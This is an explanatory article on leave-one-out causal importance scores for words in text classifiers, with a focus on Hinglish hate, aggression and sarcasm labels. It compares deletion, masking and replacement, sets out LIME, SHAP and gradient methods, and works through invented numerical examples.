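# Causal importance scores for words in text classifiers, and where they mislead for sarcasm and wordplay

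## Text classifiers, confidence and the categories of offensive language

A text classifier is a model that reads a text and assigns a probability to each label in a fixed set. On social media, the labels are often kinds of offensive language, such as hate speech or verbal aggression, and platforms use the probabilities to decide which posts to remove, hide or send to a human moderator. A causal importance score measures how much removing a single word from the text changes the probability of one label. In *Nipping in the Bud*, Chakraborty and Masud (2022) reported that these scores, computed on posts mixing Hindi and English, varied more for some labels than for others, and the reason is not obvious.

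### From a text to a probability

A classifier first splits the text into units called tokens. The simplest method is to split at every space. Swami, Khandelwal and colleagues (2018) did roughly that in *A Corpus of English-Hindi Code-Mixed Tweets for Sarcasm Detection*, with allowances for runs of punctuation and for user names. Most current models split text more finely, so a rare or misspelt word becomes two or three tokens, and removing the word may mean removing several tokens. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, combines these lists in a way that depends on which tokens are near each other, and produces one raw score for each label.

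Raw scores can be any size, so a last step, the softmax, converts them into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all:

p(label k) = exp(score k) / [exp(score 1) + exp(score 2) + … + exp(score K)]

Suppose a post gets raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for covert aggression, overt aggression and no aggression. The softmax function converts these to probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. They sum to 1, so raising the probability of one label lowers the combined probability of the others. *A Unified System for Aggression Identification in English Code-Mixed and Uni-Lingual Texts* (Khandelwal and Kumar, 2020) describes an aggression classifier that applies softmax in each of three component networks and averages the results. A model that handles several questions at once, such as whether a post is hateful and whether it is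 sarcastic, produces a separate set of probabilities for each question, so a post can score high on both.

Confidence is the probability that the classifier gives to the label under discussion, 0.67 in the example if the label is covert aggression. A score of 0.67 does not guarantee that human readers would find 67 of 100 such posts covertly aggressive, nor does it determine what a platform should do with them. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five commercial moderation services, all of which return confidence scores and let the customer choose the threshold above which a post counts as hate speech. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of implicit hate speech, a random hateful text would score higher than a random harmless one on Google's Perspective API about 83% of the time. At the threshold used in the audit, however, the service missed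 75% of the hateful texts. Because thresholds differ, a word that shifts confidence from 0.45 to 0.55 can change how one platform classifies a post and make no difference on another.

### Why anyone wants the words behind a label

An attribution method divides responsibility for a prediction among the words of the input. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) represents a text x as tokens t₁ to tₙ and uses f_c(x) for the probability the classifier gives class c. The attribution method assigns each token a number for that class, which is usually positive if the token supports the class and negative if it counts against it. Each number applies to only one class, so the same word can support "sarcastic" and have no effect on "hateful".

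There are several ways to measure how much each token affects a classifier's output. Some methods calculate how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in a token's internal representation, and others use the model's attention weights. Perturbation methods change the text and record how the output changes, without needing access to the model's internals. The causal importance score is a perturbation method, so it can be used even on a commercial service whose workings are secret, provided that the service returns its confidence.

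Moderators might use attributions when reviewing flagged posts. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), Calabrese, Neves and colleagues had 25 professional moderators from Snapchat judge 2,400 posts each. A third of the posts appeared alone, a third with the policy rule they had supposedly broken, and a third with the offending spans highlighted and tagged by function ("target", "dehumanizing comparison"). The policy rule made no difference to speed. The highlighted spans saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, with no loss of accuracy, and 84% of the moderators preferred them. However, people wrote the highlights because the best available model was too unreliable, so the study shows how much largely correct explanations help and leaves open whether automatic attributions would do the same. Participants in the study behind *HateBuffer* (2025), a tool that softens hateful comments before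 a moderator reads them, often relied on explicit expressions to decide whether a comment was hate speech. A short list of influential words suits that habit, which is a drawback when a post is hostile without using any explicit expression.

Researchers also use attributions to look for bias. Hate speech classifiers tend to treat the names of targeted groups as evidence of hate speech. Hartmann and colleagues found that the commercial services frequently relied on identity words such as "black". *UNMASK* (2026) reports the same problem in two widely used language models, BERT and RoBERTa, listing religious, racial and sexual-orientation terms among the features that influenced their predictions on a large set of public comments. An error rate alone can suggest the wrong cause. According to *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless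 statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. The gap seems to come more from wording than from the identity itself, since 8 of the 13 errors involved slurs that members of the group had reclaimed, and the gap shrank towards zero once the wording was held constant.

Wang and colleagues tested how well 16 variants of attribution serve this purpose. For each text, they measured how much the classifier's confidence changed when they swapped one group's name for another's, then checked whether the attribution on the name had revealed the problem. With BERT, the best variants were two versions of occlusion, a method closely related to the causal importance score, which removes a token and records the change. The same attributions were a poor guide for choosing the fairest of several models; directly measuring the effect of the swaps on a validation set worked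 better. The results cover explicit identity words, excluding texts that referred to groups by slurs, and provide little evidence about posts whose offence lies in the tone.

### Hinglish

The posts are in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English that people usually write in Roman letters. Linguists call this code-mixing, which means putting words, phrases or smaller units of one language into an utterance of another. *A Dataset of Hindi-English Code-Mixed Social Media Text for Hate Speech Detection* (Bohra, Vijay and colleagues, 2018) gives an example that begins "Aaj ka day humesha yaad rahega" ("we'll forever remember this day") and continues in English, "because India won the World Cup!"

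The share of English is often small. In the sarcasm corpus of Swami and colleagues, the average tweet has 22.2 tokens, including 16.1 in Hindi and 2.1 in English. The rest are items such as punctuation, names and links. Srivastava, Vajpayee and colleagues (2020), in *A Multi-Dimensional View of Aggression when voicing Opinion*, found three or more English words in only 119 of 1,001 tweets.

Two features of Hinglish make it harder to classify. Romanised Hindi has no standard spelling. In *Humor Detection in English-Hindi Code-Mixed Social Media Content*, Khandelwal, Swami and colleagues (2018) report "hai" ("is") shortened to "h" and "paisa" (a unit of currency) written as "pese". Some spellings are also words in both languages. "To" can be the English preposition or the Hindi for "but", and "is" can be the English verb or the Hindi for "this". Chakraborty and Masud add "main", which means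 "primary" in English and "I" in Hindi. A classifier can tell which word the writer meant only from the neighbouring words.

### The labels

Chakraborty and Masud's group combined five existing Hinglish corpora, on aggression, hate, humour, sarcasm and stance. Each corpus had its own instructions for the annotators who labelled the posts.

The aggression labels come from Kumar, Reganti and colleagues (2018), who collected about 18,000 tweets and 21,000 Facebook comments for *Aggression-annotated Corpus of Hindi-English Code-mixed Data*. They define verbal aggression as language intended to damage the target's social identity and lower their status. Aggression is overt when particular words or sentence structures express it openly, as in the invented example "You are a fool, stop posting." It is covert when the attack is indirect, often phrased with insincere politeness, and frequently takes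 the form of satire or rhetorical questions. Later guidelines by the same lead author, in *The ComMA Dataset V0.2* (Kumar, Nandi and colleagues, 2021), add sarcasm and give the example "When will you complete your PhD?" The question contains no rude words, but the writer goes on to ask how many more years of scholarship the taxpayer will have to fund. Text that is neither overtly nor covertly aggressive is labelled non-aggressive, for example "Our best wishes are with you."

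Aggression in this sense differs from abuse. Friends trade insults in banter without attacking each other, and most of the aggressive examples that Kumar, Reganti and colleagues print contain no abusive word. The line between overt and covert aggression is less clear than the definitions suggest. Their example of overt aggression mocks a political "gang" that contested 31 seats in a Delhi election and won 51 votes in all, and it ends with "It is amazing", which most readers would call sarcasm. The annotators also had trouble, and their chance-corrected agreement in a first trial was 0.49, where 1 is perfect. After the guidelines were revised, agreement on the three levels was slightly above 72%, apparently a plain percentage, in which case the two figures are not directly comparable.

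Chakraborty and Masud quote the United Nations definition of hate speech, which covers attacks on or demeaning language about a person or group based on religion, ethnicity, nationality, gender or another identity factor. "People from that region are all dishonest" would be a mild case. Bohra and colleagues, whose corpus supplied the hate label, used the term more loosely. One of their examples opens with "I hate my manager" and goes on to a threat, but mentions no group the manager belongs to. They marked 1,661 of 4,575 tweets as hate speech, and their two annotators agreed almost perfectly (0.98 on a chance-corrected scale). Srivastava and colleagues, who intended the label only for abuse of specific groups or communities, found 29 cases in 1,001 tweets, with an agreement of 0.47. The two corpora drew on different tweets, so the definitions cannot account for the whole difference, but classifiers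 trained on them would learn different meanings of "hate".

A sarcastic speaker means something different from the literal meaning of the words, often the opposite. Swami and colleagues give the example of a pupil who writes "I'm so happy the teacher gave me all this homework" just before a holiday. They treat sarcasm and irony as the same thing, and 504 of their 5,250 tweets are labelled sarcastic.

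Humour is the broadest category. Khandelwal and colleagues asked annotators to accept anecdotes, fantasy, irony, jokes and insults, and to reject facts and speeches that were not amusing. One accepted tweet starts like a Hindi proverb about a person who loses their way in the morning and comes home by evening, then concludes that we must thank GPS. Another contains a pun, a single form that carries or evokes two senses. It jokes that the film director Anurag Kashyap can never join a certain party because its ministers swear to work without "Anurag", also a Hindi word for affection. The reader has to take "Anurag" as both the director's name and the ordinary word to get the joke.

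Stance is the writer's position on a named target, which can be in favour, against, or neither. *An English-Hindi Code-Mixed Corpus* (Swami, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2018) labels 3,545 tweets for their stance on demonetisation, the Indian government's cancellation of 500- and 1,000-rupee notes in November 2016. "Demonetisation has caused a lot of problems for everyone" is against. The corpus has 55% of its tweets under "neither". Srivastava and colleagues relabelled a random sample of the same tweets, counting implied support and disapproval as well, and put 24% under "neither".

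These labels describe different properties, so one post can have several. Srivastava and colleagues describe a tweet that asks an opposition politician why he is against demonetisation and whether he holds shares in black money. This sarcastic rhetorical question is covertly aggressive and favours the policy. A joke that the prime minister had drunk too much on the night of the announcement is sarcastic and humorous, but non-aggressive and neutral in stance. Even within the aggression corpus, annotators could mark a single post as both a political and a gendered attack, for example.

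None of the five corpora has human labels for every category. A tweet from the humour corpus, for example, has a human label for humour but none for aggression. Chakraborty and Masud's group filled the gaps with pseudo-labels, which are labels that a model predicts, and reported that performance improved on every category. The final classifier therefore learned to recognise sarcasm and covert aggression partly from another model's guesses.

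## How the score is computed

Computing the score for one word takes two runs of the classifier, one on the whole post and one on the post without that word. For a text x, a label y and a word w in the text,

s(w) = p(y | x) − p(y | x without w)

where p(y | x) is the confidence in y on the full text. The score is positive for a word that supports the label, because confidence falls without it, and negative for a word that counts against the label. How far a score can go in each direction depends on the starting point. If the full text has a confidence of 0.94, confidence can rise by at most 0.06, so no word can score below −0.06, while a word could in principle score as high as 0.94.

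### The procedure

1. Fix the label y. This is usually the label that the classifier ranks first, but a researcher who has human labels may prefer the correct one.
2. Run the classifier on the full text and record its confidence in y.
3. Take out the first word, keep the others in order, and run the classifier again. Record its confidence in the same y, even if another label now ranks first.
4. Subtract the second confidence from the first.
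5. Put the word back and repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next word.

The procedure removes one word at a time, restoring it before removing the next. Many papers call this leave-one-out, or erasure. Deleting the word is the simplest way to remove it, and replacing it with a placeholder or another word would give somewhat different scores.

A post of n words needs n + 1 runs. A tweet of 22 tokens, about the average in the sarcasm corpus, needs 23 if each token counts as a word. The runs are independent, so a computer can process them in one batch. Each run returns a probability for every label, so the same 23 runs yield scores for overt aggression, covert aggression and any other label the model covers.

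If a classifier splits "bewakoof" (Hindi for "fool") into three tokens, it may still recognise the word when only the last token is deleted. Deleting all three together avoids this problem and takes a single run. The software library presented in *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) scores whole words by default, because fragments can be hard to interpret. Researchers who start from token scores have to combine them. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds up the scores of a word's tokens, whereas *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the largest. Both rules can miss an important word when they are applied to leave-one-out scores. Suppose the model can recognise "bewakoof" from any two of its three tokens. Deleting one token then changes little, so each token scores about zero, and so do their sum and their maximum, however much the whole word matters.

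Repeated words present a similar choice. In "Liar, liar, you are a liar", one can delete each "liar" separately and get three scores, or delete all three together and get one. LIME, an attribution method described below, deletes them together. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) gives the example of a document that contains "good" ten times, where LIME removes all ten if it selects the word. Separate deletion helps in Hinglish, where "main" might be the English adjective at one point in a post and the Hindi for "I" at another. But it may also give each "liar" a score close to zero, because the other two remain.

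### A worked example

Suppose a classifier gives "You are a pathetic liar" a confidence of 0.94 for overt aggression. The numbers here are invented.

| Word removed | Remaining text | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| You | are a pathetic liar | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| are | You a pathetic liar | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| a | You are pathetic liar | 0.95 | −0.01 |
| pathetic | You are a liar | 0.81 | 0.13 |
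| liar | You are a pathetic | 0.70 | 0.24 |

"Liar" has the highest score, followed by "pathetic". Even without "liar", confidence is 0.70, so a platform with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the post whichever single word was removed. Removing "liar" also leaves the sentence incomplete, which could account for some of the drop to 0.70. The −0.01 for "a" is too small to interpret.

The mean of the five scores is 0.084. Their variance, the average squared distance from that mean, is 0.0086. Both depend on the length of the post. If the same insult appeared in a 22-word tweet whose other 17 words all scored zero, the mean would fall to 0.019 and the variance to 0.0032, even though the classifier treated the insult the same way. A mean near zero, which Chakraborty and Masud report for every category, is therefore to be expected whenever most words in a post make little difference.

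### Probability, log-odds or raw score

The same comparison can use log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of the probability p. For "liar", the full text has log-odds of ln(0.94/0.06) = 2.75 and the shortened text has ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85, so the score is 1.90. Removing the word lowers the classifier's odds for overt aggression from nearly 16:1 to about 2.3:1.

Switching from probability to log-odds never changes the ranking of words within one post for one label, because every score starts from the same full-text confidence and log-odds rise whenever probability rises. The ranking of words from different posts can reverse. A word that takes confidence from 0.50 to 0.40 scores 0.10 in probability and 0.41 in log-odds. A word in another post that takes it from 0.99 to 0.95 scores only 0.04 in probability but 1.65 in log-odds, because probability is compressed near 1 (saturation). Results from scores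 pooled across posts therefore depend on the scale, and comparing the variance of sarcasm with that of hate requires such pooling.

Log-odds can be computed from the confidence alone, so they are available even for a commercial service, unless it rounds confidence to exactly 0 or 1, where log-odds are infinite. A researcher with access to the model can also use the raw scores from before the softmax. Poché and colleagues make these the default because the softmax makes each label's confidence depend on the raw scores of all the labels. In the earlier example, a post had raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for covert, overt and no aggression, and confidence in covert aggression was 0.67. If deleting a word raises the raw score for overt aggression to 2 and leaves the other two unchanged, confidence in covert aggression falls to 0.47. The word then gets a score of 0.20 for covert aggression, even though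 that label's raw score did not change.

Raw scores can mislead in the other direction. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a set of artificial test cases for attribution methods, includes a model in which some inputs add the same amount to every label's raw score. The softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, so these inputs don't affect any probability. A leave-one-out score computed on raw scores would still give them credit, which could mislead a moderator who acts on the probability.

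Comparisons between methods sometimes mix scales. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) computes erasure scores from changes in the next word's probability, but several of its gradient-based scores from that word's raw score. When two such methods disagree, the difference in scale may be part of the reason.

### The history of leaving one out

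The idea is older than current text classifiers. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008), in *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances*, explained single predictions by omitting one attribute at a time and recording how the probability of the predicted class changed. They already considered measuring this change on three scales: probability, log probability and log-odds.

Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016) applied omission to neural networks in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, but scored words without using labels. Their networks turn a sentence into a list of numbers, and a word's omission score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the lists for the sentence with and without the word. For example, the importance of "black" in "the black dog is running" is the distance between that sentence's list and the list for "the dog is running".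 The score measures how much removing a word changes the representation, but not whether the word counts for or against a label.

Kádár and colleagues' experiment shows how much a word's importance depends on the task. Their model had two parts, one trained to predict a picture from its caption and the other to predict the next word. The picture part was most sensitive to losing nouns. When they removed "pizza" from a caption, the best-matching image changed from a pizza on a plate to a table with salad-like dishes. The next-word part was more evenly sensitive across words and responded relatively more to grammatical words such as prepositions and determiners.

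The version closest to the causal importance score came later that year, when Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) published *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They erased words from film reviews and measured the relative change in the loss, L = −log p(correct label), which is small when the classifier is confident and right:

I(w) = average of [L(text without w) − L(text)] / L(text)

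A word's score is the average over all test examples that contain it. The printed formula has the subtraction the other way round, but only this order fits the reported scores, where helpful words are positive. With the invented numbers above, "liar" would score about 4.8 for its one sentence. Because the formula divides by the original loss, scores can become very large when the original prediction is confident and correct. If the probability of the correct label falls from 0.99 to 0.35, the score is about 104, which is the average Li and colleagues report for "masterpiece", the top word for their most accurate model. The same model gave "greatest" an average of 9.5, while the simplest of their three networks gave it 0.7. They attribute such gaps to the better model's ability to focus on sentiment words. The formula might also explain some of the gap, since a model that is more often confident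 and correct has smaller original losses, which raise its scores.

The scores were computed against the correct label, so a negative score marked a word that had misled the classifier. One negative review says that "the best way to hope for any chance of enjoying this film" is to lower one's expectations. "Best" scored −0.80, meaning that removing it reduced the loss by 80%. If the scores had been computed against "positive", the label that "best" presumably favoured, the word would have appeared helpful, so a table of scores is hard to read without knowing which label it refers to.

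Other researchers then used the score repeatedly on a single text, removing the least important word and recomputing the scores for as long as the prediction held. This procedure is called input reduction. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) found that the few remaining words often made no sense to readers, while the model's confidence stayed high. It attributes this to overconfidence, particularly on inputs unlike the training data. The same weakness could affect ordinary leave-one-out scores, because a post missing one word is also slightly unusual, though much less so than a post missing ten. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) used input reduction on a sentiment classifier, defining importance as the probability of the original label with the word minus the probability without it. The reduced texts were mostly still interpretable, and the predicted probabilities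 measured confidence well enough.

The formula was still in use in August 2026, in a system that Smetana, Neece and Khazanovich (2026) describe in *AISA*. The system assigns standard injury codes to reports of workplace accidents, using small classifiers trained on a database of about 103,000 reports. To explain a code, it deletes each word of the report in turn and subtracts the new probability of the top-ranked code from the old one, a method for which the paper cites Li and colleagues. In the printed example, the code for the source of the injury depended on "natural gas line" and "explosion", and the code for its nature on "third-degree" and "burns". Smetana and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifiers interpret the text rather than rely on a shared shortcut. But this is only one report, and the second code is called "Burns and corrosions", so a system that merely matched words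 to code names would also have highlighted "burns".

### Gradients, LIME and SHAP

Leave-one-out scoring needs only the classifier's output and has no random step, so the same model and post always give the same scores. The main alternatives differ in what they require and in which changes to the text they cover.

**Gradients.** A gradient measures how fast the output would change if the numbers that represent a token changed very slightly. Poché and colleagues describe gradients as the limit of infinitely small perturbations. Computing them requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide, but one backward pass through the network covers every token. The gradient is the slope at the original text. Removing a word is a much larger step, so the gradient will not predict the effect if the slope changes along the way. Integrated gradients reduce this problem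 by adding up slopes along a path from an empty input to the real one. Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026) used 30 steps for this in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, where the classifier judged whether medical studies were rigorous.

**LIME.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a method that also needs only the classifier's outputs. It makes many copies of the text with random sets of words missing and records the classifier's confidence on each. It then fits a linear model to these results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. In this model, each word that is present adds a fixed amount to the predicted confidence, and that amount is the word's score. The score therefore reflects the word's effect across many shortened versions of the text, whereas leave-one-out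 tests the word only with every other word in place. The user chooses the number of copies, and Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 in their timing example. They considered the method fairly robust to sampling noise, but *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) notes that later work has documented unstable results across repeated runs.

**SHAP.** Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed scores based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. For a text of n words, the score of w is

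φ(w) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [p(y | S and w) − p(y | S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other words, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of words in S. Each term is the gain in confidence from adding w to the words in S. The leave-one-out score is the term where S contains all the other words, and its weight is 1/n. "You are a pathetic liar" has five words, so the leave-one-out score would get a fifth of the weight, and the rest would go to sets that leave out at least one of the other words.

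SHAP scores add up to the confidence on the full text minus a baseline, which is the output expected when no words are known. With a baseline of 0.10, the SHAP scores for the invented example would sum to 0.94 − 0.10 = 0.84. The leave-one-out scores sum to 0.42, but their definition doesn't require any particular total, so it would be a mistake to treat "liar" as responsible for 0.24 of the 0.94 confidence.

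An exact calculation requires running the classifier on every subset of the words. The five-word insult takes 32 runs, compared with 6 for leave-one-out, and a 22-word tweet takes about 4.2 million, compared with 23. In practice people use approximations, which can take fewer runs than leave-one-out when a text is long. Zhou and colleagues used a version of SHAP that groups tokens and needed 86 altered texts for a sequence of 512 tokens.

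One comparison of SHAP and integrated gradients used 200 medical studies containing 80,901 tokens in all. Each method was tested by masking tokens in the order of importance it had assigned and averaging the resulting changes in the classifier's probability. The two methods did almost equally well, with average changes of 0.222 for SHAP and 0.225 for integrated gradients. Yet the correlation between their scores for individual tokens was only 0.37, so methods that are about equally good at finding influential words can still give the same word quite different scores.

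## What is put in place of the removed word

Measuring a classifier's confidence without a word requires choosing a second text to run it on. In the worked example above, deleting "liar" from "You are a pathetic liar" left "You are a pathetic", a fragment that hardly anyone would post. Other removal methods replace the word instead of deleting it, and they can give the same word a very different score.

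### Deleting, masking and replacing

Deleting a word means comparing the post with a shorter one. It also shifts the position of every later word and requires tokenizing the text again, so *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation (2025)* leaves the token in place and stops the rest of the model from attending to it.

Masking keeps the word's position but replaces the word with a token that has no meaning of its own. This can be a padding token, the token for unknown words, or the mask token used to pretrain models such as BERT to predict hidden words. The original post is then compared with one that has an unidentified word in that position.

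The third method fills the gap with real words. A language model reads the rest of the post and gives each word in its vocabulary a probability of appearing there. The researcher runs the classifier on each completed text and averages the results:

p(y | x without w) = Σ q(v | rest of x) × p(y | x with v in place of w)

The sum runs over every word v in the vocabulary, including w, and q is the language model's probability for v. The score is still the confidence on the full text minus this sum, but it now measures how much more w supports the label than the words likely to appear in its place.

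Suppose the language model assigns probabilities to four words after "You are a pathetic": "loser" (0.40), "person" (0.25), "man" (0.20) and "liar" (0.15). The classifier's confidence in overt aggression is 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.94 for the four completed sentences, so the weighted average is 0.926. These figures are invented, as is the one for the mask token in the comparison of the three methods below.

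| In place of "liar" | Text | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | You are a pathetic | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| A mask token | You are a pathetic ___ | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Likely words, averaged | You are a pathetic loser / person / man / liar | 0.926 | 0.014 |

After "pathetic", almost any noun completes an insult, so choosing "liar" adds little. In "My uncle is a liar", the likely replacements would include "doctor" and "teacher", so the averaged score for "liar" would probably be high. A low averaged score can therefore mean that the other words made the insult predictable.

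### A text with a hole in it

The classifier was trained on whole posts, so a post with a word missing is off-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. The classifier may respond to this difference as well as to the loss of the word. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a line from a film review, "It's also, clearly, great fun." The paper's classifier has a confidence of 0.979 that the review is positive. Replacing the comma after "clearly" with a padding token lowers the confidence to 0.890, so the comma's importance score is 0.089. Replacing the comma with the word "a" lowers the confidence only to 0.977, so most of the comma's apparent importance comes from the padding token.

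The distortion can also differ between labels. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) describes a hypothetical sentiment classifier that treats ungrammatical text as negative. Removing almost any word from "It's a masterpiece" would lower its confidence in "positive", while removing words from a negative review would change nothing. Words would therefore score high in positive reviews and near zero in negative ones, whatever they meant. The same distortion could affect any comparison of scores between categories, including sarcasm and hate.

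Kim and colleagues expect unfamiliar text to lower a model's confidence, which makes unimportant words look important. But confidence can also rise during input reduction, which repeatedly removes the least important word. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng and colleagues reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", and the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The shortened questions in the question-answering test averaged 2.3 words. People scored 80.6 on the full questions and 31.7 on the shortened ones (F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer).

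In the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", "Broncos" had a low score and was removed first, although the passage named two teams with different practice grounds. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model, not the scoring method, since the low score correctly shows that the model neglects the word. They also found that the scores were unstable. In a question about a company that won free advertising, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after they removed one seemingly unimportant word.

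The gap left by a removed word can lower the classifier's confidence or leave it too high, so no fixed correction would separate the two effects. A researcher can only change what fills the gap or change the classifier.

### Filling the gap with likely words

Kim and colleagues tested averaging on film reviews in which people had already rated the sentiment of individual words. Over 500 explanations, words rated neutral got an average score (a difference in log-odds) of 0.053, compared with 0.175 when zeros replaced the word. In a review that used "bit" to soften "disappointing", averaging also showed that "bit" counted against the negative label, because the likely alternatives included stronger words such as "very". Replacing "bit" with zeros did not show this effect.

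In a second test, they replaced the top-ranked words one after another, up to 20% of the text, and measured how quickly confidence fell. The average area under the curve (lower is better) was 0.497 for their method, 0.517 for the unknown-word token and 0.528 for zeros. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with human ratings, because the gap is small and the replacement words came from the same language model that produced the scores, which somewhat favours their method.

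The averaging takes many runs of the classifier. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, and an exact score needs one run for each. Ignoring words with a probability below 0.00001 cut this to 791 runs per word on average, with almost identical scores. Raising the cut-off to 0.001 cut it to 33 runs, and the scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the exact ones. Even at that cut-off, a 22-word tweet would take about 730 runs, compared with 23 for deletion.

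The scores also depend on the language model that supplies the replacement words. When Kim and colleagues trained their model further on film reviews, the score of "film" in one example fell from 0.256 to 0.007, presumably because the model now gave such words a higher probability. Giving every word in the vocabulary the same probability did not produce accurate explanations. Hinglish would be difficult because a language model trained on standard English or Hindi would produce poor replacements for romanised words with several spellings.

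Harbecke and Alt used the same averaging with a stronger classifier, RoBERTa, and compared the results with those of simpler methods. On film reviews, their scores correlated on average at 0.52 with those from deletion and 0.47 with those from the unknown-word token. On a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the figures were 0.25 and 0.21. Low correlations show that the methods disagree but not which is right, and Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that there is no general test for explanations.

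One of their examples helps explain the disagreement. RoBERTa correctly classed "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative. "Forced" got a high score only when likely words replaced it. The classifier's confidence in "negative" stayed very high when the replacement was "cold" or "old", but fell to 0.0007 when it was "warm", even though "thoroughly condescending" was still there. "Warm" adds evidence for the positive label, so part of the score for "forced" comes from what its replacements mean.

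### Training the classifier to expect gaps

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to scores computed from odd inputs because people take them to show what the model learned from its data. They imagine a BERT classifier that learned to rate single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word always leaves a lone mask token, which did not appear in the training data for the task. Every score then depends on the output for that token, and that output depends more on chance factors, such as the network's random starting values, than on the data. Hase and colleagues reject the more usual complaint that the cause of a drop in confidence is unclear, arguing that for a given trained model, the change to the text caused it.

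One study compared five removal methods on BERT and RoBERTa, across ten training runs with different random seeds. Each method removed the same randomly chosen 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens. The study treated a larger drop in accuracy as a sign that the resulting inputs were more unusual for the model. Hiding tokens from the model's attention and using the mask token worked best. With RoBERTa on film reviews, deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than the best method. Averaging over likely words was regularly more than 10 points worse.

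Hase and colleagues' ranking appears to contradict Kim and colleagues, but the tests differ, so the ranking is weak evidence against averaging for single words. When half or more of a text is missing, a language model has little context and may supply words that point to another label. A causal importance score removes one word at a time, so the language model can use all the others.

Their own remedy was to add to the training data a copy of each text with gaps, which kept between 5% and 50% of the tokens and had the same label. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but accuracy on texts with gaps rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between removal methods almost disappeared.

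Feng and colleagues had also retrained their models, but to be less confident when words were missing. The shortened questions then averaged 5.0 words instead of 2.3, and people's score on them rose from 31.7 to 51.6, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions. The two remedies should have opposite effects on causal importance scores, which will tend to be low for a classifier trained to keep its label when words disappear and high for one trained to become less confident.

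Hase and colleagues' version teaches the classifier to answer "sarcastic" for a tweet that has lost most of its words, even though a reader could no longer tell whether it was sarcastic. Both remedies also produce scores for the retrained classifier rather than the original, so they don't help someone auditing a commercial service.

### Removal methods in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still haven't settled on one method. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models (2026)* notes that deletion can shift the input away from the training data, and uses replacement in its own test of deletion. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions (2026)* uses a mask token, turning "He is a green hand" into "He is a ___ hand", and says this avoids out-of-distribution artifacts. Earlier experiments make that claim hard to accept. Kim and colleagues left the mask token out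 of their comparison because a classifier never sees it while learning its task. Hase and colleagues ranked it among the best methods, but their classifiers handled inputs with missing words much better after training on such inputs.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, made the most direct recent comparison of removal methods, although they tested explanations and did not score single words. They kept the 20% of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest, then either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They avoided masking for models that generate text one token at a time, because it produces degenerate outputs. An explanation passed if the selected tokens preserved the prediction better than random sets of the same size at least 55% of the time.

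Basu and Chakraborty compared deletion with replacement on seven language models and four tasks. For attributions based on attention weights, switching between the two methods changed the verdict in 5 of 28 cases. On short texts, the median gap between the methods was only 1.7 percentage points, but some gaps were much larger. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, one version of Llama scored 86.4% under deletion and 42.6% under replacement. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher figure. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating a disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The same advice would suit causal importance scores, since deletion and masking both take little compute.

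Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examine a gentler alternative that removes tokens at random, with probabilities set by their attribution scores. This approach is also biased, because an attribution method that assigns high scores keeps more of the text and can look better for that reason alone. Huang and Chan correct for this by rescaling the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of the tokens.

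### Replacing the neighbours as well

All these methods leave the other words of the post alone. Sampling and occlusion, which Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, changes them too. To score a word, it uses a language model to draw K new sets of neighbouring words. For each set, it compares the classifier's raw score with the word present and with padding in its place, then averages the differences:

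φ(w) = (1/K) Σ [s(w among neighbours k) − s(padding among neighbours k)]

Jin and colleagues used 20 sets of ten neighbouring words, so each word needs 40 runs. Words farther away stay unchanged. The method still puts padding in the word's own place, so the text still has an odd gap.

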